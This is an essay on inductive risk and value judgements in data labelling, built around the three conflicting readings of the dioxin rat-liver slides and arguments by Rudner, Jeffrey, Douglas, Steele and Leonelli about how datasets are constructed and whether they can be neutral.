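Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes a case in which experts disagreed and the consequences were serious. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then examined their organs for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results for female rats' livers. Pathologists later examined the same liver slides twice more. One did so for the EPA in 1980, and a team of seven did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, which faced regulation of dioxins. Douglas gives the number of rats that each reading found to have liver tumours:

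| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram of body weight) | 1978 reading | 1980 reading | 1990 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 (10%) | 16 of 86 (19%) | 2 of 86 (2%) |
| 1 | 3 of 50 (6%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| 10 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| 100 | 34 of 50 (68%) | 33 of 47 (70%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The regulator's reading was mostly the highest and the industry's the lowest, but this doesn't show that the pathologists found what their clients wanted. Toxicologists had adopted a new classification of liver abnormalities in the mid-1980s, and the 1990 team used it, so the table can't separate the effect of the new categories from that of the people applying them. The seven pathologists still disagreed under the new categories and had to vote on the slides, and an article about their work described agreement among four of them as "consensus".

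The main finding was the same in all three readings. Rats given the two higher doses had significantly more tumours than rats given no dioxin, and rats given the lowest dose did not. The individual figures changed a great deal but the comparison held, as it did with the rankings of image models on ImageNet and ImageNot.

Regulators needed the figures as well as the comparison. At 10 nanograms, the increase over untreated rats was about 30 percentage points in the 1978 reading and 16 in the 1990 reading. If a regulator assumes that risk rises in a straight line from zero through this point, and allows whatever dose causes one extra cancer per million rats, the regulator would allow nearly twice as much dioxin under the 1990 reading as under the 1978 one. Maine relaxed its regulation after the 1990 reading.

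The readings mattered less than the choice of whether to assume a safe dose. Some toxicologists thought that dioxin caused no cancer below a certain dose, while others thought that any dose carried some risk. A study with 50 rats per dose couldn't settle this, because it was too small to detect an increase of one percentage point in the cancer rate. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a safe dose permitted about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't, such as the United States.

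### The price of a mistake

A pathologist who isn't sure whether a growth is a tumour still has to label the slide. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid value judgements in such situations. Scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. They therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

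A short calculation shows how the harm from mistakes affects a label. Let p be the probability that a slide shows a tumour, F the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a missed tumour, with no harm from a correct label.

1. If the pathologist labels the slide "tumour", the average cost is (1 − p) × F, because the label is wrong only when there is no tumour.
2. If the pathologist labels it "no tumour", the average cost is p × M.
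3. "Tumour" is the cheaper label when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M.
4. Rearranging this gives p > F / (F + M).

If missing a tumour is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for labelling a slide "tumour" is a probability of 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. A pathologist who thinks a slide has a 20% chance of showing a tumour should therefore label it "tumour" in the first case and "no tumour" in the second, even though the slide and the pathologist's opinion of it are the same.

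Someone who has never thought about how bad each mistake would be still applies a threshold. Always choosing the more likely label, for example, amounts to treating both mistakes as equally bad. Rudner made a similar point about statistical significance, quoting a textbook's statement that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. He thought that scientists who made such decisions without noticing were less objective than those who made them openly.

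Douglas extended the argument from accepting hypotheses to earlier stages of research, including labelling data. In dioxin studies, seeing a tumour on a slide where there is none could burden industry with needless regulation, while missing a real one could expose the public to a dangerous chemical. Douglas concluded that pathologists who can foresee these consequences ought to weigh them when they label a doubtful slide.

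This doesn't permit them to see whatever they like, because Douglas accepts using values to decide how much evidence is enough, but not using them as evidence. Wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to think that it is. Values also matter little when there is almost no chance of error, or when an error would affect nobody outside the field, as in research on beams of atoms.

Even if pathologists don't know which dose each rat received, how strictly they define a tumour can change the measured effect of the treatment. Suppose a lenient pathologist finds tumours in 10% of untreated rats and 40% of treated ones, and a strict pathologist rejects the doubtful cases. If those make up five percentage points in each group, the strict pathologist gets 5% and 35%, and the difference is still 30 points. But if the doubtful cases are all in treated rats, the strict pathologist gets 10% and 35%, and the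 difference shrinks to 25.

Douglas reports that most of the doubtful growths were in the rats on the two higher doses. The livers of these rats also showed other signs of poisoning under the microscope, so pathologists could guess the dose even when blinded. Blinding is still worthwhile because it makes it harder to favour one side deliberately, but it couldn't make the labels independent of how strict the pathologists were.

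### Leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey thought Rudner's argument showed that if accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and report probabilities instead. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. Suppose scientists think there is a 97% chance that the batch is safe. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children may require much more certainty, while a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys may be satisfied with 90%. Declaring the batch safe would endanger children, and declaring it unsafe would deny the monkeys a vaccine that the vet would have used. If the scientists report 97% instead, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether to use it.

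This is a good argument for keeping uncertainty in the dataset. If the 1990 team had published seven verdicts on each slide, a regulator could have counted a slide as positive when two pathologists saw a tumour, and a critic could have required six. Such a dataset is more neutral than one with a single label per slide, in the practical sense that people with different priorities can use it.

Rudner had anticipated this move, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has accepted the hypothesis that 97% is the right figure, which again requires deciding whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that his view faced serious difficulties, including this one.

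Rudner's reply is less damaging in practice than it sounds. If the true probability could be anywhere from 95% to 98%, the vet will still use the vaccine and a doctor who requires 99.9% still won't. Uncertainty about a probability matters only when it is large enough to change a decision. Scientists can also make less precise claims. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, has advised its authors to give a range when they can't justify a probability, and an order of magnitude when they can't justify a range.

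Users can only correct for choices they know about, which is a more serious difficulty. Seven pathologists' verdicts on a slide show how far they disagreed under the new classification, but not what they would have found under the old one. The share of votes is also not the same as a probability, since all seven may have learned from the same textbook. Douglas similarly objects to leaving values to policymakers because scientists take many of the risks at stages of research that policymakers never see.

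The blog post *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) adds that somebody can nearly always make a reasonable technical case for another method or more data. A company with enough money can usually find a qualified expert to make it. If so, even the probability that scientists are supposed to provide will be disputed.

The format required for an answer can also reintroduce value judgements. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the format in which they must communicate. For instance, if a ministry wants every chemical labelled "low", "medium" or "high" risk, an adviser whose estimate falls near a boundary has to choose a label and should consider which mistake would be worse. Annotators face the same kind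 of choice whenever a form gives them only two options.

Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests a compromise in which scientists state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and offer several policies that serve different goals. Dataset makers could similarly publish one set of labels for users who mainly want to avoid missing tumours and another for users who mainly want to avoid false alarms. They would still have to decide which users to provide for, but each user could see the assumptions behind the labels.

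Philosophers of science have moved away from the ideal of value-free research in recent decades, as Stamenkovic (2024) observes. But Dressel's *Inductive risk* discusses a less strict version of the ideal, that scientists should avoid significant value judgements "as much as possible". Showing that scientists can't avoid every such judgement doesn't refute this version, because they may still be able to avoid some.

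### Better and worse constructions

Critics of neutrality often say, correctly, that all data is constructed, but datasets can still differ in quality. Since every dataset is constructed, that fact can't explain why some serve their purpose worse than others. Högberg and colleagues say that recognising the choices behind a ground truth will make it "better, sharper, more useful", which only makes sense if some ground truths are better than others.

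Finding a choice in how data was prepared doesn't show that the choice did harm. A critic also has to identify a reasonable alternative, show that it would have changed the outcome, and explain why the change would have been an improvement. Obermeyer and colleagues did all this for the algorithm that predicted the cost of care, but most criticism doesn't go that far. Högberg and colleagues suggest that merging the mushroom classes may have introduced errors, but admit that nobody knows how many papers would have reached different conclusions if the classes had been kept separate.

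To find out, they propose building several ground truths for the same problem and testing models on each. They acknowledge that this is more expensive, but argue that the expense should be weighed against the consequences of relying on a model that doesn't suit its task. Building several is sensible for medical scans but probably excessive for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

The philosopher Sabina Leonelli takes a position between treating data as given and treating it as mere construction. On Leonelli's relational account, an object becomes data when somebody treats it as possible evidence for a claim and can pass it on to other people, not because of what it is in itself. The same photograph of a street might be data about traffic for an engineer and about fashion for a historian, but not data at all for someone who only hangs it on a wall.

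If data is always evidence for some claim, then anyone who calls a dataset neutral also has to say what it is for. The labels from the rat livers are good evidence that high doses of dioxin cause tumours, because three groups with different clients and categories all found this. They are much weaker evidence of how many rats developed tumours. On Leonelli's account, we can still be wrong about what the slides support, because wanting them to support a claim doesn't make them good evidence for it.

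The account is less helpful when nobody knows what the data will be for. The toxicologists in 1978 could not have planned for every later use of their slides, and the makers of a popular benchmark can't consult future users. But they can keep the original material. Pathologists could disagree about the rat livers in 1990 only because someone had kept the slides.
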